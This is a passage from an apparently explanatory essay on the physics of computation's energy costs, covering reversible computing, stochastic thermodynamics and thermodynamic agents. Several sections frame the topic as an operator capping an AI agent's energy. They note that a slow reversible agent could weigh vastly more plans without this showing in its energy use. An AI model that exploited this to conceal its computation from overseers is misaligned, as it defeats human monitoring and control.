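At the opposite extreme, Klaus-Jörn Lange, Pierre McKenzie and Alain Tapp found in 1997 that a reversible machine needs only a constant factor more memory than the ordinary one if it may take exponentially longer. Their machine explores the tree of all states that could lead to the same result without keeping a history, as a person can get through a simple maze by keeping one hand on the wall. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*, by Harry Buhrman, John Tromp and Vitányi, combines this method with Bennett's. With k checkpoints, the reversible machine takes time S × 3^k × 2^O(T/2^k), where O(T/2^k) means at most a constant times T/2^k, and uses memory of order kS. With no checkpoints the time is exponential, and with log T checkpoints the method becomes Bennett's.

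Nobody knows whether a reversible machine can always keep both time and memory within a constant factor of the ordinary machine's. Michael Frank and Josephine Ammer, in *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017), proved that it sometimes cannot if both machines can use a certain oracle, an imaginary device that answers particular questions in one step. This suggests that the overhead is real but doesn't prove it for machines without the oracle. Li, Tromp and Vitányi conjectured in *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* that every reasonably fast general method is a version of the checkpoint game. If they are right, the extra memory is unavoidable.

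The open question matters less than it might seem to an operator who rations energy, because an agent with 11 times the memory and 58 times the time could already run a computation of 1,024 segments without erasing its intermediate results.

### The price in speed

A reversible program can run backwards as easily as forwards, so something has to push the machine in the right direction. *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (Bennett, 1982) uses RNA polymerase as a model, an enzyme that copies a gene from DNA into RNA one letter at a time. Random thermal motion drives each step, and sometimes the enzyme steps backwards and removes the letter it has just added. In bacteria it copies about 30 letters per second and dissipates about 20 kT per letter. If the supply of raw materials were 10% above the level at which forward and backward steps balance, the enzyme would take 11 steps forward for every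 10 back. It would dissipate kT ln(11/10), or about 0.1 kT, per letter of net progress.

Bennett imagined a whole computer that works this way and called it a Brownian computer. If the push dissipates energy ε per step, forward steps outnumber backward ones by a factor of e^(ε/kT). For pushes well below kT, the net speed is proportional to ε, so a machine that runs at half the speed releases half the heat per step. If a machine's parts attempt a billion steps per second, a push of 0.001 kT produces a million net steps per second. A trillion net steps then take 12 days and dissipate a billion kT, or 4 × 10^-12 joules at room temperature. Erasing one bit per step at the Landauer limit would release about 700 times as much heat.

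With no push, the machine would wander at random and take about n² steps to reach the end of an n-step computation. Even with a weak push, it would keep drifting back out of its final state. Bennett solves this by dissipating more energy in the last step. In the example, an extra 10 kT or so gives a 95% chance of finding the machine in its final state, however long the computation was.

This partly answers Norton's argument that thermal jiggling imposes a minimum energy on every step. A Brownian computer needs good odds of success only at the end of the computation, because a later forward step makes up for a backward one. Condon and colleagues note that accounts of the unpushed machine also leave out the energy needed to reset it. If the machine could be at any of a trillion positions, returning it to the start takes at least kT ln(10^12), or about 28 kT. That is tiny for a trillion steps,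 and they cite a 2024 design that needs neither a push nor a reset.

The Brownian computer also shows why an irreversible program needs more energy than a reversible one. When an irreversible program drifts backwards, it can enter states that would have led to the present one but never occurred. These typically outnumber the states on the actual path by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a weakly driven machine would get lost among them. To keep the computation moving forward, the machine must use more than kT ln m of energy per step, where m is the average number of possible predecessors of a state. A typical irreversible computer loses about one bit per step, so m is about 2 and the minimum is again kT ln 2. In a reversible program every state has only one predecessor, so m is 1 and the minimum is zero.

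If a single Brownian computer has a fixed time for its work, doubling the number of steps means doubling its speed, which doubles the heat per step and quadruples the total heat. A cap on energy therefore limits how many steps the machine can take before a deadline. Without a deadline, the cap doesn't limit the number of steps as long as the machine can keep slowing down.

Errors limit how slowly any particular machine can run. They occur at a fixed rate per attempted step, and a slower machine makes more attempts for each step of net progress. Bennett estimates that a copying system with one error per 10,000 attempts would make about one error per 1,000 letters when dissipating 0.1 kT per step, and that at 0.0001 kT its output would be almost all errors. No physical law sets the error rate. Bennett regards it as a limitation of the hardware, which designers could reduce with higher barriers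 against wrong steps, lower temperatures or heavier parts, though each of these makes the machine harder to build.

Fredkin and Toffoli proposed a design that would dissipate nothing even at full speed. Perfectly elastic balls travel through a maze of fixed mirrors and collide with one another. The presence or absence of a ball stands for 1 or 0. Each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's path, so an initial error of one part in 10^15 would make the paths unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. Bennett adds that even in a perfect machine, the changing gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble the paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the paths would dissipate energy, so Bennett considers the slower Brownian design more realistic.

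### Many slow machines

An agent that has to answer quickly can make up for slow hardware by using more of it. If heat per step is proportional to speed, 100 reversible processors running at a hundredth of full speed do as much work per second as one at full speed and produce a hundredth of the heat. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* describes this as the most promising application of reversible computing, because AI systems already divide their computations among many processors.

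Michael Frank studied how this advantage grows with the size of the machine, and Hannah Earley later derived the limits in *Engines of Parsimony* (2020). The limits arise because a computer produces heat throughout its volume V but can release it only through its surface, of area A. Each step in an irreversible machine produces at least a fixed amount of heat, so the total number of steps per second can grow only in proportion to A.

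In a reversible machine, heat per step is proportional to the speed r of each part, so heat per second is proportional to r². A machine of volume V therefore produces heat in proportion to Vr², but can release it only in proportion to its surface area A. The highest sustainable speed is proportional to √(A/V), and the total number of steps per second to V√(A/V), or √(AV). If a computer is made 100 times as wide in every direction, its surface area grows 10,000-fold and its volume a million-fold. An irreversible design can then do 10,000 times as much computing per second, and a reversible one 100,000 times as much, although each part of the reversible machine runs at a tenth of its former speed.

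The gain depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. An agent can compare a million separate plans on a million slow processors, but a chain of reasoning in which each step needs the result of the last takes ten times as long on them. Building the extra processors also takes energy and materials, which the calculation of heat per step leaves out. Frank and Earley now work at Vaire Computing, a company Earley co-founded to build commercial reversible chips.

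### What still takes energy to clear

When a reversible computation ends, its input and answer are still in memory. If the machine needs that memory for something else, it has to clear them, which does require a minimum amount of energy. That minimum depends on the length of the shortest description of the input and answer.

Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, proposed a way to assign entropy to a single definite state rather than to a probability distribution over states. The entropy is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a full description of the state, called its Kolmogorov complexity, K. For a long string of coin tosses, K is almost always about the length of the string, but it can be much smaller if the string has a pattern.

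Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010) argue in *Information Distance* that a machine turning a string x into a string y must pass at least K(x) − K(y) bits of entropy to its surroundings, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces a string. K is almost zero for blank memory, so clearing x releases at least about K(x) × kT ln 2 of heat. For a record of a trillion coin tosses at room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10^-9 joules. A trillion binary digits of pi look just as random, but a short program generates them. If that program is 10,000 bits long, the machine can run it backwards to turn the digits into zeros and then erase the program, releasing 2.9 × 10^-17 joules, a hundred million times less.

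Even random data can take little energy to clear if the machine has several copies. Bennett's example is seven identical tapes that record the same series of coin tosses. A machine can subtract one tape from each of the other six, digit by digit, which leaves six blank tapes and one random one. Only the random tape takes energy to erase.

These savings depend on finding the pattern. A machine that erased the digits of pi without detecting it would release the full trillion bits' worth of heat. No general procedure can calculate K for every string, and a machine with limited time may miss the shortest description. In most physical processes, such as melting ice, the waste falls in inverse proportion to the time allowed. Bennett and colleagues note that the waste from erasing a string can fall more slowly than any computable function. An agent clearing its own scratch work avoids this difficulty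 because it already has the program and input that produced the data. Data from outside are harder to clear, and Robin Hanson addresses them in his work on reversible agents.

*Generalized Zurek's bound on the cost of an individual classical or quantum computation* (2023) shows that a machine need not incur the full minimum cost of a computation as heat. The minimum cost of turning x into y is K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that recovers x from y, and some of it can take the form of noise in the result or complexity in the procedure. For example, a device with a built-in copy of a random string could erase the string while releasing little heat, because the copy would remain in the device. An operator who measured only the heat would miss this part of the cost, so the accounting has to include any such device.

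The energy needed to clear memory at the end therefore doesn't depend on how long the machine worked. Suppose two agents receive the same 1,000-bit question and each answers yes or no. One considers a thousand plans and the other considers a trillion, and both uncompute their scratch work. Each finishes with the question and a one-bit answer, which take at most about 1,001 × kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10^-18 joules, to erase. If the second agent also ran slowly enough to make the heat from its steps negligible, we couldn't tell from its total energy use that it had considered a billion times as many plans.

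### Energy held instead of spent

One proposed limit does cover reversible steps. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a quantum system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to reach a state perfectly distinguishable from its present one. Lloyd based his figure for the fastest possible computer on this theorem. It applies to reversible operations such as NOT as much as to irreversible ones such as AND, because it limits how fast a physical state can change, whether or not information is lost.

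A system with one joule of energy can change state at most about 6 × 10^33 times per second. These changes don't use up the energy, so in a year the system could go through as many as 1.9 × 10^41 of them. By comparison, dissipating a joule at room temperature allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Even a component with only kT of energy could change state up to 2.5 × 10^13 times per second, thousands of times faster than the clock of an ordinary processor. An operator could in principle slow an agent down by limiting the energy its machine holds, but the limit would have to be extremely tight, and it would not cap the total number of steps the agent could take.

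In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017), the physicist Stephen Jordan disputes even the limit on speed. He accepts the theorem behind it but rejects the assumption that each computational step must take the machine to a state perfectly distinguishable from the previous one. A quantum state can spread over many successive stages of a computation, so one step changes it only slightly. Jordan describes idealized systems in which the number of steps per second, relative to the average energy, grows without limit as the computation gets longer. He concludes that a limit on computing speed needs assumptions beyond energy, such as a maximum density of information and a maximum speed for signals.

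## Costs set by speed, wiring and inputs: stochastic thermodynamics

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a random bit and none for a reversible step, but these limits aren't enough to work out how much energy a given machine needs for a given job. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call Landauer's limit "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". A machine can reach the limit only if its designers can use any physical process, but real computers have to finish on time and repeat the same process every clock cycle, and such constraints nearly always add heat. The group also argues that a reversible computer in regular use would still dissipate energy. A single run need not dissipate any, but overwriting the old input with a new one does.

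Stochastic thermodynamics, which physicists have developed over the past few decades, describes systems that change quickly and are far from equilibrium. David Wolpert and Artemy Kolchinsky used it to analyse circuits, and David Doty, Anne Condon and others have recast the results for computer scientists. On their account, the energy a computation needs depends on how fast the machine works, how its parts are connected and which inputs it usually receives.

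### Necessary heat and wasted heat

Measured in units of kT ln 2, or bits, the heat a machine releases equals the drop in its entropy plus its entropy production. The drop in entropy depends only on the function the machine computes and how often each input occurs, so once these are fixed, a designer can reduce the heat only by reducing entropy production, which depends on the machine.

A machine can erase a bit without producing any entropy, even though erasure is logically irreversible. In an example from Condon and colleagues, a bit starts as a known 0. The machine lets it become random, which can absorb kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings, and then erases it, which releases the same amount, so the whole cycle releases no net heat.

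A computer wastes some energy because of its inputs and some because of its hardware. In *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics*, Wolpert (2019) calls the first part mismatch cost. It occurs when the inputs come in different proportions from those that would waste the least energy. The second part, residual entropy production, remains even with ideal inputs. In a wire, all the heat is residual, because a wire only passes on the bit it receives and so loses no information. Wolpert notes that wires often produce most of a computer's heat, in which case an energy meter mainly measures the movement of data rather than the logic.

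### A gate built for the wrong inputs

Suppose an AND gate keeps only its output, and its four possible inputs are equally likely. Condon and colleagues prove that the least wasteful gate releases, on each input,

log₂(probability of the output ÷ probability of the input)

bits of heat. The output is 0 three-quarters of the time, and each input has a probability of one quarter. On 00, 01 and 10 the gate therefore releases log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and on 11 it releases none. The average is 1.19 bits, which is exactly the drop in entropy, so this gate wastes nothing.

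If the same gate receives only 00, the output is always 0, so the entropy doesn't fall and no heat is necessary. The gate still releases 1.585 bits of heat every time, and all of this wasted heat is mismatch cost.

A gate designed for mostly 00 inputs would release more heat on other inputs. For inputs that share an output, the second law requires the sum of 2^(−heat) to be at most 1. The table compares the gate above with one designed for inputs that are 00 in 98% of cases, 01 in 1% and 10 in 1%.

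| Input | Heat from gate designed for equal odds (bits) | Heat from gate designed for mostly 00 (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 1.585 | 0.03 |
| 01 | 1.585 | 6.64 |
| 10 | 1.585 | 6.64 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

On the inputs it was designed for, the second gate releases an average of 0.16 bits, about a tenth as much as the first gate would. If all four inputs become equally likely, its average rises to 3.33 bits, of which 2.14 are waste.

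Erasing a biased bit with the one-particle cylinder's partition still in the middle also incurs a mismatch cost, which is 0.37 kT when the bit has a 90% chance of being 0.

Wolpert argues that no erasure procedure can avoid this waste for all input odds. If a procedure wastes no energy, running it backwards must restore the original odds of 0 and 1. But erasure always ends with a 0, so the reversed procedure always starts from the same state and produces the same odds. The erasure procedure must therefore waste energy on inputs with any other odds.

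Clocks make the problem worse. A clocked computer repeats the same physical process in every cycle, so the same set of odds minimizes wasted energy each time. The actual odds usually change as the computation proceeds, so they cannot match that set in every cycle. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that every modern clocked digital computer unavoidably wastes some energy this way, whatever it is made of.

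### Why a single run has no minimum of its own

A gate releases some average amount of heat on the input 00, but how much of that heat was necessary depends on which other inputs were possible. The same 1.585 bits can come from a process that wastes nothing under one distribution of inputs, yet be entirely wasted under another. Computer scientists usually rate an algorithm by its worst case, the input on which it takes longest. Condon and colleagues point out that entropy production has no sensible worst case in general, because it is defined only for a probability distribution over inputs.

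An operator can therefore use stochastic thermodynamics to ask how much energy an agent's machine needs on average over a given mix of problems, but the theory gives no minimum for a single run. Zurek's approach, which measures entropy by the length of the shortest program, gives a minimum for a single run, but no general procedure can calculate it.

Heat also depends on how familiar the data are. The second gate in the table releases over 200 times as much heat on 01 as on 00, although it performs the same logical step. If hardware ever came close to the thermodynamic limit, an agent might use more energy when thinking about something unusual, even if it took no more steps.

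### Erasing a bit that has a copy elsewhere

Wiring can cause waste even when a computation as a whole is logically reversible. Condon and colleagues imagine that Eve sends copies of a random bit to Alice and Bob, who are far apart and cannot communicate. Alice then sets her copy to 0. The pair of bits goes from 00 or 11 to 00 or 01, so its entropy stays at one bit and no information is lost. But Alice doesn't have Bob's copy, so to her the bit is random, and erasing it releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, all of which is entropy production. If she had Bob's copy, she could subtract it from her own and release no heat.

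This waste is called modularity cost because it occurs when a self-contained part of a machine discards information still available in another part. Wolpert and Kolchinsky showed how to calculate it. The mutual information of two systems is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. For Alice and Bob, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit before the erasure and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits afterwards. A gate produces at least as much entropy as the mutual information it destroys between its own bits and the rest of the circuit.

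Uncomputing avoids modularity cost, because the gate that clears a scratch bit also acts on the bits that determined it.

### The same gates in a different order

Modularity cost can make two circuits with the same gates release very different amounts of heat. Condon and colleagues compare two circuits that check whether n random bits are all 1. The first, a tree, combines the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. The second, a chain, combines the first two bits, then combines the result with the third bit, and so on. Both use AND gates that write their results to blank bits, and both must erase the inputs and all intermediate results. Condon and colleagues' formulas give these figures for 1,024 bits.

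| | Tree | Chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND gates | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Erasures | 2,046 | 2,046 |
| Successive rounds of AND gates | 10 | 1,023 |
| Drop in entropy (bits) | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Entropy production (bits) | 506 | 2.2 |

The chain wastes little heat because its running result soon becomes predictable. After ten inputs, the chance that all of them were 1 is less than one in a thousand, so erasing the result releases almost no heat. The first layer of the tree produces 512 results, each with a one in four chance of being 1, and erasing each one releases 0.81 bits of heat. The tree's waste grows in proportion to n, while the chain's never exceeds about 2.2 bits. However, the chain needs about a hundred times as many rounds as the tree.

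Measured by gates and erasures, the two circuits do the same amount of computing, but the tree releases about 50% more heat. Fast parallel circuits don't always have to waste energy. With Toffoli gates, the tree could uncompute its intermediate results instead of erasing them, which would eliminate almost all of the waste.

Sorting is a more practical example. Batcher's network, a standard sorting circuit, uses about n log² n gates. Its waste grows only in proportion to n when it sorts n random bits, but in proportion to n log² n when it sorts n distinct numbers in random order. In the second case, the waste grows faster than the drop in entropy.

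Condon and colleagues also designed a sorting circuit that wastes no energy if every order of the inputs is equally likely. It makes a sorted copy of the list reversibly, then erases the original one bit at a time. For each bit, it calculates the probability of a 1 from the sorted copy and the remaining bits, then uses an erasure gate suited to that probability. If the sorted list is 0111, there were four possible original orders, so the entropy falls by two bits and the circuit releases exactly two bits of heat. In their design for sorting bits, the number of erasure gates grows with the square of the length of the list. They assume that engineers can build any gate the second law permits and run it infinitely slowly, which they acknowledge is an idealization.

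### How hard it is to find the best gates

A designer choosing the best gate for each place in a circuit has to know how often each input reaches that place. Condon and colleagues prove that finding the optimal heat values is PP-complete when the circuit's own inputs are random. PP is a class of yes-or-no problems, such as whether at least half of all possible inputs make a given circuit output 1. A PP-complete problem is among the hardest in this class, and computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve such problems in every case.

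The proof adds an erasure gate to the output of an arbitrary circuit. The best gate releases at most one bit of heat when erasing a 1 if and only if the circuit outputs 1 at least half of the time. Anyone who could quickly calculate the best heat values could therefore quickly determine whether the circuit does so.

This matters less in practice because a designer can run the circuit on random inputs and count the outcomes. By the paper's formula, about 29,000 trial runs are enough to choose an erasure gate that, with 99% probability, releases at most 0.01 bits more than the best one on average. If computer scientists are right about PP, the result rules out a fast exact method, but it doesn't stop an agent from making its own hardware much less wasteful.

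### Energy as a measure of complexity

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Wolpert and colleagues want it to include energy as well, and Condon and colleagues propose entropy production as the quantity to minimize. An earlier proposal by Erik Demaine and others assigned each irreversible operation an amount of energy based on the information it discards. Wolpert and colleagues object that a measure based on Landauer's limit leaves out entropy production, which accounts for almost all the heat from actual computers.

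There are some results of the kind Condon and colleagues hope for. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of states. In at least one physical model, the automaton with the fewest states among those that do the same job also produces the least entropy. But the researchers know of no general theorem for how much entropy a circuit must produce if it has to finish within a given number of rounds. Without such theorems, nobody can convert an amount of computation into a minimum amount of wasted energy, except for particular circuits and inputs.

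### The cost of finishing on time

The figures for circuits above assume that every gate works infinitely slowly. Physicists have proved several "speed limits" that give the least entropy a process must produce if it has to finish in a set time. In the version that Wolpert and colleagues present, entropy production in units of k is at least

D² ÷ 2A,

where D is the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the states, and A is the average number of jumps between physical states during the process. When a machine erases a random bit, the probability of a 0 rises by a half and that of a 1 falls by a half, so D = 1. If the memory jumps between states once on average, the machine wastes at least 0.5 kT on top of the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT. If there is time for 100 jumps, the minimum waste is 0.005 kT. At a fixed rate of jumps, halving the time doubles the minimum.

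A related result applies to an object moving through a fluid, such as the glass bead that Bérut and colleagues used as a memory. The minimum energy wasted is the average squared distance the object has to travel, divided by the time taken and by the object's mobility, which measures how easily it moves. Moving a two-micrometre-wide bead one micrometre through water in one second takes about 4 kT to overcome drag. The bead is already in the right place half of the time, so erasing the bit in one second wastes at least about 2 kT. Taking ten seconds reduces this minimum to 0.2 kT.

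Precision also requires a minimum amount of energy dissipation. If a molecular motor runs steadily and the distance it covers each hour typically varies by 1%, it must dissipate at least 20,000 kT per hour, according to another theorem that Wolpert and colleagues describe.

An agent with no deadline can avoid most of the waste due to speed by running slowly, as Bennett's Brownian computer does.

### A neural network made of springs

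Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, applies this kind of reasoning to the type of computation AI models perform. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. It computes each number in a layer by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adding a constant and applying a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which are called the network's parameters. Inference means using the trained network to turn an input into an output.

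In Tkachenko's model, each number is the position of a physical part, and a spring pulls the part towards the value that the previous layer calls for. The total energy is

(κ/2) × the sum of (actual position − required position)²,

where κ is the stiffness of the springs. When every part is where it should be, the energy is zero, whatever the input and the parameters.

Take a network with a single part whose position x should be twice the input u, and a spring that stretches when x is away from that value. If an operator moves u slowly from 1 to 3, x follows from 2 to 6 and the spring hardly stretches, so the network multiplies u by 2 while the operator does almost no work. If the operator moves u quickly, x lags behind, the spring stretches, and friction turns the operator's work into heat.

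Thermal motion makes the parts jiggle, so the energy is never exactly zero. The work needed for a slow change then depends on the free energy, which Tkachenko proves is the same for every input and every choice of parameters. The proof replaces the positions of the parts with the gaps between their actual and required positions. This change of variables doesn't stretch or compress the space of possible states, and it makes each gap behave like an independent jiggling spring. The free energy then depends only on the number of parts, their stiffness and the temperature, so switching slowly from one input to another takes no net work.

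The spring network avoids Landauer's limit in a different way from Bennett's method. Erasing a digital bit forces two long-lived states into one, but the network has only one resting state for each input, and that state moves smoothly as the input changes. Tkachenko concludes that the limit applies to memory with several stable states, not to computation.

The conclusion depends on whether the accounting includes whatever holds the input in place, which the model puts outside the network. If that device is a digital memory, it has to clear the old input before it can store the next, and clearing it has the thermodynamic cost that Wolpert and colleagues raise against reversible computing.

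### Inference at full speed

A network that has to answer in a limited time does need energy. By the same rule as for the bead, the minimum is the total squared distance that the parts travel, divided by their mobility and the time available. The parts must also travel far enough for the result to stand out from the thermal jiggling. Combining the two requirements gives

energy ≥ d × kT × Γ × (τ_L ÷ τ),

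where d is the width of the widest layer, Γ measures how clearly the signal stands out from the noise, and τ is the time allowed. τ_L is roughly the time a disturbance takes to spread through all the layers, and it grows with the square of their number.

The network doesn't produce an answer if it is run faster than it can settle. Reliable inference needs a Γ of about 10 or more, but a network with a higher Γ takes proportionally longer to settle. At the fastest useful speed the two effects cancel, leaving about kT of energy for each number in the widest layer.

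The cost therefore grows with the width of the network rather than with the number of multiplications. For a model with 65 billion parameters, Tkachenko estimates about 10^-14 joules per token. A digital machine that erased 16 bits per operation at the Landauer limit would need about 10^-8 joules, and current hardware uses roughly one joule. If anyone could build such a network, an energy cap that seemed strict for digital hardware would hardly restrict it.

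Tkachenko tested the theory by simulating a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with 64 inputs, 20 units in a middle layer and 10 outputs. When the inputs changed slowly, the work fell in inverse proportion to the time allowed and came within 4% of the theoretical minimum. When they changed too quickly for the network to follow, the work was low, but accuracy dropped to chance. Accuracy also collapsed when the work fell below the scale set by thermal noise. The results support the calculations for a simple network, but the simulation used the same idealized springs as the theory, so it doesn't show that anyone could build the machine.

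The theory also doesn't cover attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text, or normalization, which keeps the numbers within a workable range. The figure for a large language model is therefore an extrapolation from a simpler kind of network. It excludes the energy needed to convert data, control the machine, correct errors and store the parameters after training. A model that reasons by writing tokens must also store them, and if it uses digital memory, it must eventually erase or uncompute them.

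### Why learning has a cost that slowness cannot remove

To train the spring network, an operator holds the input at an example and the output at the correct answer. The two usually don't fit the current parameters, so the springs stretch, and their tension gradually pulls the parameters towards better values. The energy in the stretched springs serves as the training error.

Presenting the examples more slowly reduces the energy needed to move the parts, but Tkachenko finds that changing the parameters also dissipates energy. Thermal motion makes each parameter fluctuate, with an energy of about kT. For learning to stand out from this noise, training has to lower the average energy of the springs by at least about kT per parameter, and that energy becomes heat. Different examples also pull the parameters in conflicting directions, which produces more heat without improving the network. The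 minimum heat for the whole of training is a few kT per parameter. For a model with 671 billion parameters, kT per parameter adds up to about 3 × 10^-9 joules.

D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, reach a different result for one of the simplest forms of learning. They consider a digital machine that fits a straight line through the origin to a set of points, then erases the data and keeps only the slope. The minimum heat depends on the entropy of the data minus the entropy of the slope. With numbers stored to 24 bits of precision, and equal amounts of signal and noise, each point has about 52 bits of entropy. Fitting a million points therefore releases at least 1.5 × 10^-13 joules, roughly ten million times as much as a few kT for the single parameter.

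The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they count different things. D'Ambrosia and colleagues count the energy needed to erase every data point, though they acknowledge that reversible methods for fitting a line exist. Tkachenko counts the energy needed to settle the parameters and leaves out the handling of the data. Either count could apply to an agent that learns from a borrowed data set, depending on who has to clear the memory. The two agree more closely on inference. Once the slope is known, multiplying a number by it is reversible apart from rounding, so D'Ambrosia and colleagues find that the minimum energy required is close to zero.

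About 90% of the minimum energy needed to fit the line is due to the precision of the stored numbers. Their last bits are almost random, so erasing each one takes nearly as much energy as erasing a fully random bit, even when noise in the data makes those bits useless for finding the slope. D'Ambrosia and colleagues also work out how much data a profit-seeking developer should use if more accurate models attract more customers. Beyond a certain point, extra data improve the model too little to justify the energy, and that point comes sooner as the price of energy rises.

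## The cost of observing, remembering and choosing

An agent can clear its scratch work by uncomputing only if it still has the data that the work started from. A robot that watches a changing world keeps taking in data that it may be unable to recover later. On one view, an agent's minimum energy use therefore depends on the information it gains and loses, not on how many steps it spends thinking.

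### Maxwell's demon

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now known as Maxwell's demon, that guards a door between two containers of gas at the same temperature. The demon lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One container heats up and the other cools down, apparently without any work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

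Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in 1929, with the engine that Ladyman and colleagues later used to defend Landauer's principle. In the version that Bennett (1982) describes, the demon starts with a blank memory, traps the molecule in one half of a box and records which half it is in. The demon uses this record to choose which way to let the molecule push a piston across the empty half, which turns kT ln 2 of heat into work.

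Szilard and Brillouin thought that the measurement must use up at least as much energy as the demon gains. Bennett described a way to measure that uses almost none. The demon's memory is a magnet so small that it can only point up or down, and it starts in a known direction. A sideways magnetic field removes its bias toward either direction. As the field slowly fades, even a very weak influence from the molecule is enough to determine which way the magnet points. The energy lost to friction can be as small as one likes if the demon works slowly.

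At the end of the cycle, the molecule can be anywhere in the box again, and the demon's memory holds the only record of where it was. Clearing that record releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which cancels the gain. If the demon instead writes the next measurement over the old one, the heat is released during the measurement. Bennett still attributed this heat to the loss of the old record, because a demon with blank memory could make the same measurement without releasing it.

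John Earman and Norton objected that this explanation is circular, because physicists derive the thermodynamic cost of erasure from the second law, which the demon seems to violate. In *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, Bub (2002) defended Bennett's position that destroying information has a minimum cost and acquiring it has none. Bennett later accepted much of the objection but maintained that the principle explains how real devices obey the second law.

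### A robot in a maze

In *Reversible Agents*, the economist Robin Hanson (1992) applied the same reasoning to robots. He asked which activities would still have a thermodynamic cost for a robot running on reversible hardware, and found four: reaching goals, observing a changing world, running indefinitely in a finite memory, and exchanging messages.

Hanson's robot moves around a grid maze, using four rods to feel for a wall on each side. It is looking for food, in the form of blank tape that it can fill with unwanted data. If the walls never move, the robot can record every reading until it finds the food, then retrace its path and undo each measurement on the way. It returns to the start with a clear memory, knowing that it has eaten but not where it found the food. The whole trip requires no minimum amount of energy.

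Remembering where the food was takes up memory that the robot can't use for anything else. If the food could have been in any of 1,024 squares, storing its exact location takes 10 bits. Storing only which of 16 regions it was in takes 4 bits. If the goal is to leave the maze and stay out, the robot can first reduce its records to a short set of directions to the exit. It then has to keep or erase at least part of those directions, because it won't go back to undo them.

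Physical goals work similarly. A bridge has lower entropy than the materials it is made from, and an agent can't recover the difference while keeping the bridge up. It can take down the scaffolding, so the scaffolding need not add to the minimum energy required. On this account, two robots that build the same bridge need the same minimum energy, even if one compared a thousand times as many designs.

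### When the walls move

If a wall moves after the robot has recorded it, the robot can no longer use the wall to undo the record. By Hanson's rule, erasing a record wastes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the robot would give that record based on everything else it knows or can observe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a wall has appeared or disappeared since the robot checked. If the robot checks again, the old record matches nine times out of ten, and erasing it wastes 0.15 bits. One time in ten it doesn't match, and erasing it wastes 3.32 bits, so the average waste is 0.47 bits.

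The robot can reduce this waste by summarizing what it sees before the world changes. When it reaches a dead end, it can undo its readings as it backs out and tag the path in memory as a dead end. Once every path from a junction has a tag, a single tag can replace them all. Individual walls can then move often without wasting much energy, as long as dead ends usually remain dead ends.

A robot that runs indefinitely also can't keep its whole history or reverse everything it has done. Hanson adapted Bennett's checkpoint scheme to this case. The robot has n levels of checkpoints. Each level has k memory registers and two processors, so one can compute forwards while the other reverses earlier work. Every kⁿ cycles, which Hanson calls a "grand period", the robot has to erase one register. It first compresses the register's contents as far as it can by comparing them with a later register.

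The table gives the waste per cycle for a register of S bits. Here e is the fraction of a register's bits that each processor wastes through friction in a cycle, and q is the fraction of the old register that remains after compression. The robot takes in fS bits of observations per cycle, and a fraction c of them go out of date within a grand period. Hanson gave the formulas but not the example, which uses a million-bit register, k = 4, n = 5, e = one millionth, q = 1%, c = 10% and 1,000 bits of observations per cycle.

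| Source of waste | Bits per cycle | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friction | 2neS | 10 |
| Erasing the old register | qS/kⁿ | 10 |
| Observations that go out of date | cfS | 100 |

A longer grand period reduces the waste from old registers but needs more levels, and therefore more processors and more friction. Hanson suggests making these two sources about equal. Observations then waste less than friction only if

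f < 2ne/c.

In the example, the limit is 100 bits of observations per cycle, or one ten-thousandth of the register. Hanson expected most agents with an ordinary interest in their surroundings to exceed it, which would make observation their largest thermodynamic cost. He called the model crude and noted that storing the observations until the end of the grand period might limit the robot even sooner.

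The inequality also shows why slowing down helps a robot less than it helps an isolated computer. Slower hardware has less friction, so e falls. But the world changes more during each cycle, so c rises, and the robot ends up with more records it can't undo.

Exchanging messages can take much less energy than observing nature, because another agent can cooperate. Two robots can store copies of everything they send each other and "unsend" it before the end of a shared grand period, for example by handing back the physical tape. If the sender has forgotten the message, or if it takes longer than a grand period to arrive, one of them has to spend energy to erase it.

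Hanson expected these costs to become important fairly soon. The energy wasted per logic operation had fallen tenfold every five years for decades, and he cited a forecast that it would drop below one bit's worth by 2015. The forecast was far off. In 2025, Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimated that modern computers still operated at about a billion times the Landauer limit, so the costs in Hanson's table would be a negligible part of a present-day robot's energy use.

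### Memories that don't predict

Later work made the cost of remembering more precise. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered any physical system that responds to a changing signal, from an enzyme to a computer. The system's memory is the mutual information between its state and the present signal. Its predictive power is the mutual information between its state and the next signal. They proved that when the signal changes, the system dissipates on average

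kT ln 2 × (memory − predictive power),

with both measured in bits. They call the difference "useless nostalgia".

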